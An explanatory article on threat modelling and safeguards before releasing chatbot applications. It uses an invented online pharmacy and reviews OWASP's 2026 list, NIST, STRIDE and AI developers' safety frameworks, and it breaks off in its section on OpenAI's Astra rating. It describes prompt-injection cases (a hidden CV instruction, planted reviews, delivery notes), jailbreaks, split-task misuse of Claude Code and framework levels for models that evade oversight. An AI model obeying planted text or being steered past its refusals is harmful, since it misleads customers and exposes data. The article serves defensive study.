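# Security protocols and preventive measures before the release of chatbot applications

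## How a chatbot application is built and how it can cause harm

A chatbot application is a program that people write to in ordinary language and that replies using a large language model, a type of software that produces text. Shops, banks and clinics use these applications to answer questions and, increasingly, to carry out tasks such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Security protocols and preventive measures are the steps a developer takes before public release to prevent foreseeable misuse and failure, limit the damage they do, or stop them quickly. Misuse is deliberate use of the application to cause harm, while failure is unintended harm. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

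Two companies usually build a chatbot. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a language model and offers it to others. The application developer builds a product on that model by adding instructions, data, tools and an interface. One company can do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

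### From a typed question to an answer

A language model is a mathematical function. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In the example from CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, the text is "Mary had a little" and the likeliest next word is "lamb". Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare a chatbot to a film script with the assistant's lines torn off. Software feeds the script so far into the function, adds one word, feeds the longer script back in, and repeats this until the reply is complete. (The actual unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word.)

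The function ranks words using parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than rules written by people. The parameters start out random. A training algorithm gives the model a passage without its last word, compares the prediction with the true word, and adjusts the parameters to make the true word slightly more likely. The model becomes fluent after trillions of such examples. People then flag unhelpful or problematic replies, and their corrections are used to adjust the parameters again. Most of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this later stage.

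An online pharmacy, invented here as an example, has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, looks up orders and issues refunds. The pharmacy is the application developer. It rents a model from a provider through an API, which lets one program use another. The chatbot can search patient leaflets and product pages, including customer reviews. It uses one tool to read the order database and another to issue refunds. The pharmacy's customers include older people taking several medicines, parents buying for children, and carers ordering for someone else.

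Suppose a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that a parcel has not arrived and asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The application combines this message with other text before sending it to the model. The pharmacy's instructions come first (answer only from the leaflets, send urgent cases to a pharmacist), along with a description of each tool the model can use. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A search component then adds leaflet passages on ibuprofen and blood pressure, and the customer's new message comes last. The provider may also insert a message, and according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, developers may not be aware of it. The parts of this text that the customer cannot see make up the hidden context.

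Because the answer depends on the state of the order, the model will probably first output a tool call, a short formatted message with the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number. Ordinary program code reads the call, queries the database and appends the result to the conversation, and the application runs the model again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model produces a message that marks the end of its turn. If the pharmacy has installed an output check, the draft reply goes through it before appearing on the screen. This check is often a classifier, a separate model or detector that scores text as harmful or harmless. The application handles a refund the same way, except that the tool call moves money.

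### What sets this software apart

An ordinary program gives the same result for the same input, so a programmer who has tested an input once can rely on the outcome. A language model can give different replies to the same input, partly by design. The software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, because replies read more naturally when they occasionally include less likely words. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely words, and at zero it should always pick the likeliest one.

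A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature is set to zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to server load. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the texts differ from that point on. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes one of the company's tests, in which 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

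A chatbot's answers can vary in wording without becoming less accurate. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, had a success rate close to 96% each of the three times it was given the same software-testing task. Small changes in the question seem to affect the output more than repetition does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs on GPT-4o mini, an older small model, and that slightly altered prompts raised this to 57%. Customers rarely phrase a question the same way twice, so the second figure is closer to what a pharmacy will see. The developer needs to test a dosage question many times, because one correct answer does not show that the chatbot will answer it correctly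 again.

A language model also receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In a conventional database program, the developer can keep them apart. If someone types "delete all orders" into a web form, the right technique ensures that the database only stores those words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this technique has no counterpart in a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the interview. Text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions in this way is called a prompt injection. Providers train their models to favour the developer's messages, and OpenAI's rules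 give no authority by default to text that comes back from a tool. Such training makes the wanted behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and David C thinks a complete fix may never be found.

Finally, a chatbot has to accept whatever people write, whereas an order form can reject everything except an order number. *Risk Management for AI Chatbots* (McCallum, 2023) describes the unsafe inputs as "any stream of human language", which covers the safe inputs too. Word filters therefore work badly. If the pharmacy's chatbot blocks the word "overdose", it also blocks a parent asking for help because a toddler has just got into the medicine cabinet.

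### A user, an outsider, or nobody

Some users cause harm deliberately. For example, a customer of the pharmacy who has received a parcel may claim that it never came, and rephrase the claim until the model generates a refund call. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes a real case in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. A related form of misuse is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

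An outsider can cause harm without using the chatbot. For example, an attacker posts a review of a cough syrup on the pharmacy's site and hides in it an instruction to send readers to another web shop that sells counterfeits. When an honest customer later asks about the syrup, the search component adds the review to the hidden context, and the chatbot recommends that shop. Checks on the customer's message would not catch the attack, because the harmful instruction is in the review.

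A chatbot can also cause harm without anyone intending it. For example, if a mother asks how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old, the search component may return the adult leaflet, and the chatbot may then state the adult dose. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer an answer that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour the answer, the customer sued, and the airline had to pay $812.02.

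Other classifications divide the causes of harm differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions. OpenAI groups a model misled by a malicious website with a model that misunderstands its task, and puts wrong medication doses under "execution errors". It is useful for an application developer to treat outsiders as a separate category because the remedies differ. Identity checks and refusals act on the person typing and don't stop text that an outsider has planted in a review. All three causes can still lead to the same harm. A chatbot may grant an unearned refund because a user lied, because it read planted text or because it misread a message, and a cap on refunds limits the loss in every case.

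Security specialists also treat attacks and accidents together. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit project that publishes guidance on software security, bases its list of the ten most critical risks for language-model applications on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, ahead of the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning an application can do more than its task requires. Misinformation and exposure of the hidden context rank lower. Several of the ten risks arise largely in what the developer builds around the model.

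### What comes with the model and what the developer must add

A chatbot application inherits the safeguards of the model its developer chooses. The model's provider tests it for dangerous capabilities under published policies known as safety frameworks, trains it to refuse certain requests, and may also filter traffic through the API. These safeguards differ widely between providers. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 attacks, each several messages long, to elicit harmful content such as encouragement to self-harm from four companies' products. Through the API, the attacks succeeded in 62% of runs against Google's Gemini, 62% against OpenAI's model and 2% against Anthropic's Haiku.

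The layers around a model can change how often a chatbot complies. Meta AI's public product complied in only 5% of runs because a classifier blocks many requests before the model can answer. Gemini's public app complied in 67%, no better than its API. ChatGPT's app complied in 38%, but it mostly ran a different model from the one behind the API figure, so the effect of its extra filters is unknown. With 60 runs per system, the exact percentages are imprecise, but chance does not explain a gap between 2% and 62%.

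The audit did not cover unearned refunds or a wrong dose for an honest customer. A provider can do little about these harms because it lacks the information that the pharmacy has, such as the login, the order history, the leaflets and the refund rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledges that in an application that runs over the API, the model cannot establish whether there is an end user separate from the developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model rarely has full information about the user's situation, or any information about the safeguards outside the model.

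| Task | Model provider | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Trains refusals; may filter traffic | Chooses the model; adds rules specific to medicines |
| Identity of the customer | Has no reliable information | Checks login, age and account |
| Documents | Trains the model to favour instructions over data | Decides which leaflets and reviews the search can return |
| Refunds | Trains general caution about irreversible actions | Sets the cap and decides when staff must approve |
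| Incidents | Publishes known weaknesses; issues new versions | Keeps logs, switches off tools, contacts customers |

CoSAI describes a similar case in which a prompt injection gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting it. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping its tenants' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation that deploys the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it may use and for having a response plan. The pharmacy is both the application developer and the deploying organisation. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, because otherwise each company blames another.

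Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), doubt that the components can be separated as cleanly as that principle assumes, because each party sees only the part it manages while the effects of the parts combine. They imagine an employee writing "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, the model writes its reply accordingly, and a passing complaint ends as a formal report. This could happen without any component malfunctioning. Although the example is hypothetical, the objection is sound. CoSAI's rule still settles who repairs each component, but it makes no one responsible for the interactions between components unless the application developer takes this on. The developer is the right party to do so, because it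 alone puts the components together and can test them as a whole.

### Foreseeable risks and the value of acting early

A risk is foreseeable if a competent developer could have anticipated it before release from known incidents, testing or careful thought. The developer needs to predict only the kind of harm and roughly how it would happen, not the exact words of an attack. Courts use the term more narrowly when deciding liability. By the broader standard, the pharmacy could have anticipated all three of its harms, because OpenAI names wrong doses in a public document, the $1 car made the news in 2023, and David C's warning covers the planted review. Jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet are a harder case, because the developer can foresee that one will work but not what it will be.

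Repairs made after release often come after a flaw has already harmed someone. The pharmacy may recover a refund, but it cannot reverse a dose that a child has swallowed. It may not even learn of the harm because, as Steel and colleagues point out, users harmed by a chatbot rarely stop being customers, and often no one else finds out. News of successful tricks spreads faster. McCallum described users posting screenshots of them as trophies while the company rushed to fix the flaw.

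Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software. A wrong dosage answer may have no faulty line of code for a programmer to find, as a bug in a refund form would. The pharmacy cannot adjust the model's parameters, which the provider controls. It can reword its instructions, replace a document or add a filter, but any of these changes may disturb answers that used to be right, so it has to test again. Structural choices are harder to change. If the chatbot has had access to the whole customer database from the first day, narrowing that access means rebuilding the application while people are using it. If nobody set up logs, there is no record to help work out what went wrong.

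Work before release cannot remove every risk. OpenAI acknowledges that some situations appear only at scale and that no training process covers them all. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk. The pharmacy should consider this separately for refunds and for doses, because it can cap the money lost to a bad refund but cannot limit the harm from a wrong dose in the same way.

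## Listing foreseeable misuse and failure before release

Developers need a written list of risks before they can decide which ones to accept. Security engineers call this a threat model, and it describes who or what could cause a harm, how it could happen, and what it would damage. Threat models were first developed with attackers in mind, but one for a chatbot must also cover accidents. The online pharmacy should therefore ask a pharmacist and someone who handles complaints to help write its threat model, because programmers tend to think of attacks on software and overlook accidents such as a misread label.

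### From a drawing to a list of cases

The team first draws the application as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box is a part that stores or processes data: the customer's browser, the pharmacy's server, the provider's model, the search component, the leaflets, the reviews, the order database and the refund tool. Each arrow shows what data moves between two parts and in which direction. Drawing the diagram often reveals a data flow nobody intended. For example, the order-lookup tool may send the model a customer's whole record, including past prescriptions, when the customer asked about only one parcel.

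Next the team marks every arrow that carries text from someone outside the pharmacy. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a checklist from a security company, advises developers to map all such places, including uploaded files and emails, and to work out the worst that malicious instructions in the text could do. The chat window and the reviews are easy to spot, but the delivery note is easy to miss. Customers type it at checkout ("leave with neighbour"), the database stores it, and the model later reads it as part of an order record from the pharmacy's own system. A filter on the chat window does not check this note, so someone with few rights can write text that a model with more rights reads and acts on. OWASP, the nonprofit behind the top-ten list of risks, describes the same weakness in feedback forms and support tickets, in a passage quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's Japanese column *なぜ今、OWASP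 Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026).

The team then lists the people involved and what each wants. A refund fraudster wants money, and a counterfeiter wants the pharmacy's customers. A former partner may want to know which medicines someone takes. Most people on the list, such as the mother asking about paracetamol, want nothing improper. The team includes them because they can come to harm through an ordinary request.

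The team uses this to write its cases, each a sentence or two long and listing every step that leads to the harm. A misuse case starts from a hostile aim, such as the fraudster's false claim about a parcel, and ends with the loss of both the goods and the money. A failure case starts from an ordinary request, such as the mother's, and ends with the child swallowing too much. Failure cases are harder to invent because there is no attacker to imagine. One way to find them is to follow the arrows and ask what would happen if the content were missing, out of date, or about someone else. Chemical engineers have long used a similar method, called HAZOP, to check the pipes of a plant.

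### Scoring the cases

The pharmacy scores the severity of each case as 1 for an annoyance, 2 for a small loss of money, 3 for a breach of one person's privacy, 4 for an injury or a large breach, and 5 for death or permanent injury. It scores likelihood as 1 for less than once a year, 2 for yearly, 3 for monthly, 4 for weekly, and 5 for daily. Likelihood is how often the harm itself would occur without safeguards, not how often the chatbot would give a wrong answer that might lead to it. Each entry also lists a safeguard, a test that the safeguard could fail, and one person responsible for both. The pharmacy and the scores below are invented.

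| Case | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Safeguard | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lies about a missing parcel and gets a refund | 2 | 5 | 10 | Refund cap; staff approve repeat claims | Head of payments | Rephrase a false claim many times |
| Chatbot shows one customer another's order | 3 | 3 | 9 | Lookup works only for the logged-in account | Database lead | Ask for other people's order numbers |
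| Planted review sends customers to a counterfeit shop | 4 | 2 | 8 | Search excludes reviews | Website editor | Plant harmless test reviews |
| Script floods the chatbot and runs up the bill | 2 | 3 | 6 | Spending limit per account | Operations lead | Simulate a flood |
| Chatbot states an adult dose for a child | 5 | 1 | 5 | Approved text only; otherwise a pharmacist replies | Chief pharmacist | Ask dosage questions in many wordings |
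| Person in crisis learns a fatal amount of a medicine | 5 | 1 | 5 | Refusal, with a route to human help | Chief pharmacist | Run conversations written by clinicians |

When the cases are ranked by severity times frequency, the two that could kill someone come last, with half the score of refund fraud. This ranking is misleading because the numbers on both scales are only ranks. Multiplying them counts a death as two and a half times as bad as losing the price of a parcel. It also counts a daily event, scored 5, as two and a half times as frequent as a yearly one, scored 2, when it is 365 times as frequent.

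Averages hide even more. If a refund cap brings the first entry down from 10 to 4, the average of the six products falls from 7.2 to 6.2 and the register looks safer, although nothing has changed for the child. Accuracy figures have the same problem. Suppose the chatbot answers 200,000 medicine questions a year and gives a wrong dose in one of every 10,000. If one in 50 of those wrong doses poisons somebody, a chatbot that is right 99.99% of the time poisons someone every two and a half years on average.

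A sounder rule is to consider severity first. The pharmacy can decide that no entry with severity 5 goes to release without a working safeguard and a passed test, however unlikely the harm, and use the product of severity and likelihood only to order the other entries. In the written path, the team has to state what the customer asks, what the search returns and what the customer then does. This guards against imagining a chain of events so long that almost any error ends in a death. The rule also relies less on the likelihood scores, which are little more than guesses for events that have never happened.

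### Checklists for what the team missed

A team that lists risks from memory may not notice what it has left out. Eric (2026) describes a small test of this in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on the Taiwanese site iThome. Before opening OWASP's new list, Eric wrote down the most important risks that came to mind: prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. These matched four of the ten entries, but Eric had not thought of tampered components or poisoned data. It therefore makes sense to brainstorm first, so that published lists don't narrow the team's thinking, and then check the result against them.

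OWASP published the third version of its list in August 2026. The 2025 ranks in the table come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security-software company Invicti.

| 2026 entry | Rank in 2025 | What goes wrong | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | Text makes the model depart from its developer's instructions | A planted review steers customers to another shop |
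| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals private data to someone with no right to it | A stranger learns what a customer takes |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | The application has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs | The refund tool accepts any amount |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software package from outside is faulty or tampered with | An update to the search software contains hostile code |
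| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the data that trains the model or that it consults | An intruder edits a stored leaflet |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use computing power without limit | A script sends endless long questions |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on a plausible but false output | A parent follows a wrong dose |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7 | A user extracts instructions, tool descriptions or retrieved documents | A fraudster reads the refund rules and tailors a claim to them |
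| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index that finds passages by meaning returns forbidden or corrupted text | A search brings up notes on another customer |
| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | A reply contains code that the customer's browser runs |

A weakness can rank lower in the new list without having become less dangerous. Improper output handling fell five places while OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by the software-security company ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to other entries becoming more urgent.

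The generative AI profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, AI 600-1, takes a wider view and names twelve risks. Four concern content: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; violent, hateful or dangerous material; obscene or abusive material; and "confabulation" (confidently stated falsehoods). Five concern harm to people's rights or to society: loss of privacy, harmful bias, infringement of intellectual property, the spread of disinformation, and environmental costs. The other three are weak information security, hidden problems in components from other companies, and "human-AI configuration", which covers people who trust a system too much or become attached to it. Model providers deal with most of the weapons risk, since their safety frameworks set capability thresholds for it. The entry on misplaced trust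 is more useful to the pharmacy. An answer about ibuprofen on its own website carries the pharmacy's authority, so a customer may not check it against the leaflet.

STRIDE is an older aid, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 for ordinary software. The name is made up of the initials of six kinds of attack, and the team goes through all six for each box and arrow in its drawing. In a chatbot they take a slightly different form:

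- Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. A user may claim to be a customer's carer, and a line in a review may claim to come from the pharmacy.
- Tampering means altering data, including the leaflets and reviews that the model reads.
- Repudiation means denying an action. If the logs don't show why the model called the refund tool, the pharmacy cannot settle who asked for the money.
- Information disclosure covers the hidden context as well as the customer database.
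- Denial of service includes running up the bill, because the pharmacy pays its provider for every token.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that one should not have. A customer cannot issue a refund, but the model can, so whoever steers the model borrows its rights.

STRIDE is the most thorough of these aids on attacks, because it covers every part of the drawing. But it has no category for errors that harm honest users, so a team that used only STRIDE would miss the pharmacy's worst case, in which a mother receives a wrong dose. The OWASP and NIST lists both include that kind of error. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 document also has an appendix that maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including AI 600-1, which helps a team avoid recording the same risk under several names.

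### How OWASP ranked its list

Earlier versions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, OWASP also checked that judgment against recorded incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the team's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for about three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for the rest. OWASP gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the view of hundreds of specialists.

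The practitioners' vote and the incident data matched on the disclosure of sensitive information but differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom and which was near the top in the incident records. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh in the combined list, and Invicti thinks even that is probably too low. The pharmacy has good reason to agree, because its own most serious case is misinformation.

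Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident records alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti interprets the low count as a sign that the defences work.

That may be true, but under-reporting would produce the same low count. Public databases, including *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* with its more than 7,000 entries, contain only what someone has noticed and disclosed. If the pharmacy's chatbot obeyed a planted review, the conversation would look normal and the customer would shop elsewhere. If the pharmacy did find out, it would have little reason to announce it. Vulnerability databases mostly catalogue flaws in products that many organisations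 install, so a weakness in one shop's chatbot would rarely appear there. New disclosure rules may not fill this gap. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems ...*, describes Europe's newest reporting duty, which took effect in September 2026, as aimed at other problems.

Several specialists say injection has not become difficult, which suggests that defences are not the main reason for the low count. In June 2026, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson believes that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. A Help Net Security headline, also from June, *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, is hard to reconcile with injection's place outside the top ten. Still, some of this fits OWASP's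 account. A fooled model that cannot reach anything valuable causes no incident worth recording, so limits around the model could lower the count even while injection stays easy.

How the records were sorted may matter as much as either explanation. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system, such as prompt injection, on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and the resulting damage, such as misinformation, at the centre. If a planted text makes a chatbot reveal an address, the record will probably describe a leak, and a classifier may well file it under disclosure. Records that state the damage but not the cause would lower prompt injection's ranking and raise misinformation's, regardless of how well companies defended themselves.

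Counts of successful attacks are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Records of attempts are also needed, and companies keep those in private logs. Meanwhile, the pharmacy should not lower its likelihood score for the planted review because the public count is low. Its own drawing is better evidence, because it shows that strangers can write reviews and that the model reads them.

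### What is known about actual misuse

Model providers have evidence that public databases lack, because they can examine the accounts that use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless. Another case began a few weeks later. According to the news site Claw Times, OWASP's round-up of eight incidents from early 2026 includes a campaign against Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop code that exploits flaws.

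People with such aims want a capable general-purpose model and would gain little from a pharmacy's chatbot, but other users could try their methods on it. For example, a user can say she is a nurse and then, in three separate messages, ask about the largest safe dose, the effect of alcohol and the time until symptoms appear. The pharmacy should list this as a misuse case and test whole conversations as well as single questions.

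Reports of this kind cover only cases that a provider detected, considered serious and chose to publish, so they don't show how common misuse is. They are unlikely to include a false claim about a parcel. The pharmacy has better evidence of refund fraud in its own files. The team can base its initial likelihood score on the number of false claims that already arrive by telephone and web form, but should then raise it because people can repeat the same story to a chatbot many times.

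### Judging foresight after the fact

Developers can list risks before any incident has occurred, which partly answers the objection that a list drawn from past incidents prepares them only for past harms. Wilson says the risks on the OWASP list were purely theoretical when the project first compiled it. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list and later moved up to third, and NTTデータ先端技術 notes that OWASP added little to the entry's content when it moved. It interprets this as a sign that a danger people had already anticipated had begun to appear in practice.

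In interviews by ReversingLabs, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that people can inspect and approve conventional software because it is fixed, but cannot do the same for an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, because it produces its behaviour afresh on each run. He would rather put the effort into detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes, though detection would come too late for the child who has swallowed the dose. His argument is strong against trying to list every input or reply, but it has less force against listing harms, because endless conversations with the pharmacy's chatbot can still end in only a limited number of bad outcomes. According to Eric, defenders using OWASP's diagram start with the damage they must prevent and work outwards to the possible entry points.

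Hindsight makes it harder to judge what the pharmacy should have foreseen. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. All were given the same background facts, but those who were also told how the war ended judged that ending more likely than those who were not. After a poisoning, it will seem obvious that the question could lead to the wrong leaflet, even to people who would not have thought of it beforehand.

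A dated register offers some protection against this. It records what the team considered before release, how likely each harm seemed and why, and nobody can quietly change it afterwards if the pharmacy keeps every version. The team should also record which lists it checked, who took part, and which cases it set aside and why. Otherwise a missing entry could mean either that the harm was hard to foresee or that nobody looked.

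The register can also count against the pharmacy, because it proves that the team knew about a risk it left open. A manager who worries about this has a reason to leave risks out, or to pad the register with every conceivable harm at likelihood 1. Requiring a safeguard, an owner and a test for each entry makes padding more work. Omissions are harder to prevent, though a reviewer from outside the team can compare the register with the published lists and ask about the gaps.

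The register also goes out of date whenever the drawing changes. If the pharmacy later lets customers upload photographs of their prescriptions, the model gains another source of text from strangers. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images as an increasingly practical form of injection that few applications defend against. The team would have to add an arrow for the photographs and repeat the steps for that part of the system before switching the feature on.

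## How AI developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability

The pharmacy can estimate from past cases how often customers will lie about a parcel. Model providers have no such record for the worst harms their models could contribute to, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. The largest providers therefore measure what a model can do and tie their safeguards to the result. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

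The frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic follow broadly the same reasoning. Each company describes a path to severe harm, for example someone with basic laboratory training who wants to make a known pathogen. It sets the threshold at the least help that person would need from a model. It then tests whether new models can provide that much help, and leaves a margin because tests can miss things and models improve between tests. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that stays below it needs no special protection against that harm, so the approach depends on measuring the ability correctly.

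### Google's five steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, starts by identifying risks in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and a joint category for AI that speeds up AI research or evades human control. For each area, Google's staff write scenarios and define "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. In the weapons area, a model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

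The next step, inherent risk assessment, covers what the model could do without safeguards. Google carries out this assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since attackers may do the same. They also set an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marked the critical level, scores were rising by 5 points a month, and the next assessment was three months away. The alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, Google would need to lower the alert threshold to 50 or test every six weeks. (The numbers are invented, but Google does provide for both adjustments.)

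When a model passes an alert threshold, Google begins the mitigation step, working out how close the model is to the critical level and drawing up a response plan. Most plans combine two kinds of protection. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's parameters, because a thief can strip out every safeguard. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, suspending accounts and verifying users. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may simply move the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test turns out to have been too easy, but it also lets the company cancel an alert that a model has just triggered.

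Google then tests the model with its safeguards in place to assess the residual risk. For a model at a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk of severe harm is now acceptable. The final decision falls to what Google calls "the appropriate governance function", which can weigh how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. Google gives no figure for acceptable risk and concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

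Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers weapons, and another covers a model that understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A model at a tracked level needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case. Unlike an alert threshold, which indicates that a critical level may be near, a tracked level marks a smaller danger that needs its own safeguards now.

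### OpenAI's two documents and Anthropic's two columns

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole production process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

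OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model it rates High in capability. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, because it could do damage inside the company or after being stolen, even if it is never released. If OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, exists mainly to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a far lower bar for severe harm than the older document does, counting a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. It also adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks and sorts abilities into three tiers. In cybersecurity, the top tier repeats the older document's definition of Critical almost word for word. As a safety margin, OpenAI says it treats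 a test result as the least a model can do, since better tools and prompts may bring out more, and that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped that approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a table that lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another.

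In the row on automated AI research, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is much more demanding than its own plans. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to fund ambitious security research, and to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious employee with full access could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

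Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a risk report, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the jailbreak-finding goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's findings with those of paid outsiders. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

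| Company | Thresholds | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Tracked and critical levels | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | An internal governance body |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group and under a board committee's oversight |
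| Anthropic | One for each of four threats | The company's own planned safeguards, described in risk reports | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |

The companies differ in which dangers they track. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but Google and OpenAI do.

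### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI first placed a model at its top level, Critical, in 2026. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find zero-day flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

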